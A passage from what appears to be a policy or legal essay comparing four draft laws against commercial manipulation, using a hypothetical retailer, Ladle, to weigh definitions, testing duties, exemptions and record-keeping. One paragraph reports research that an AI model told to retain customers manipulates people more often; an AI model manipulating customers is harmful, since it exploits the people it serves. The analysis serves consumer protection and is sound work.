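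The AI-only draft makes most sense when a good general law already covers everything else, or when the danger comes almost entirely from one kind of product. It would be a poor choice as the only protection against commercial manipulation, because it would miss the false countdown, the easiest violation to prove, and give Ladle a reason to replace its learning algorithm with a table of rules.

A mistake about the definition matters less in the draft with added duties than in an AI-only ban. If Ladle wrongly decided that its logistic regression was not a learned system, it might skip the tests, but the ban would still protect its customers. Under an AI-only ban, the same mistake could leave them with no protection. Legislators could therefore accept a simple definition with a few doubtful cases in the draft with added duties.

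Testing could be a burden for a small shop that rents a chatbot. One solution is to exempt small traders if they use a supplier's system unchanged and the supplier has tested it. The exemption should end if the trader tells the system to keep customers from leaving. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's goal strongly affects how often it manipulates people, so a supplier's tests of a neutral assistant would be little guide to how the same model behaves when told to retain customers.

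The functional draft avoids arguments about inference. It resembles the remedy in *Null Compliance*, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act uses a similar idea for software that makes contracts by itself. The draft covers scripted personalisation as well as learned systems, and a regulator can often prove personalisation by visiting a site from several accounts. It would even cover Ladle's A/B test while software was assigning visitors to the two layouts, but not the winning layout once everyone saw it.

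That last gap is serious, because a company could escape the functional draft by manipulating all its customers in the same way. The draft may also cover too much. A website that greets people by name would have to keep records, so the law would need an exception for trivial personalisation. It would also need to limit how long companies keep records, because the records could contain private conversations about debt or illness.

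The general ban with added duties is the best of the four for a legislature starting from nothing. Adding the record-keeping duty from the functional draft would improve it, because Ladle would then have to log who saw the extra pages whether or not its regression counted as a learned system. A legislature that already has a strong consumer law can add only the duties.

New York's experience suggests two safeguards for the testing duty. Companies should file their results with the regulator in a common format, because documents scattered across company websites are hard to find and compare. Companies also need a reason not to hide bad results. The law could reduce the penalty for a company that finds a problem in its own tests, fixes it promptly and compensates affected customers, and impose a substantial fine on companies that don't test at all.
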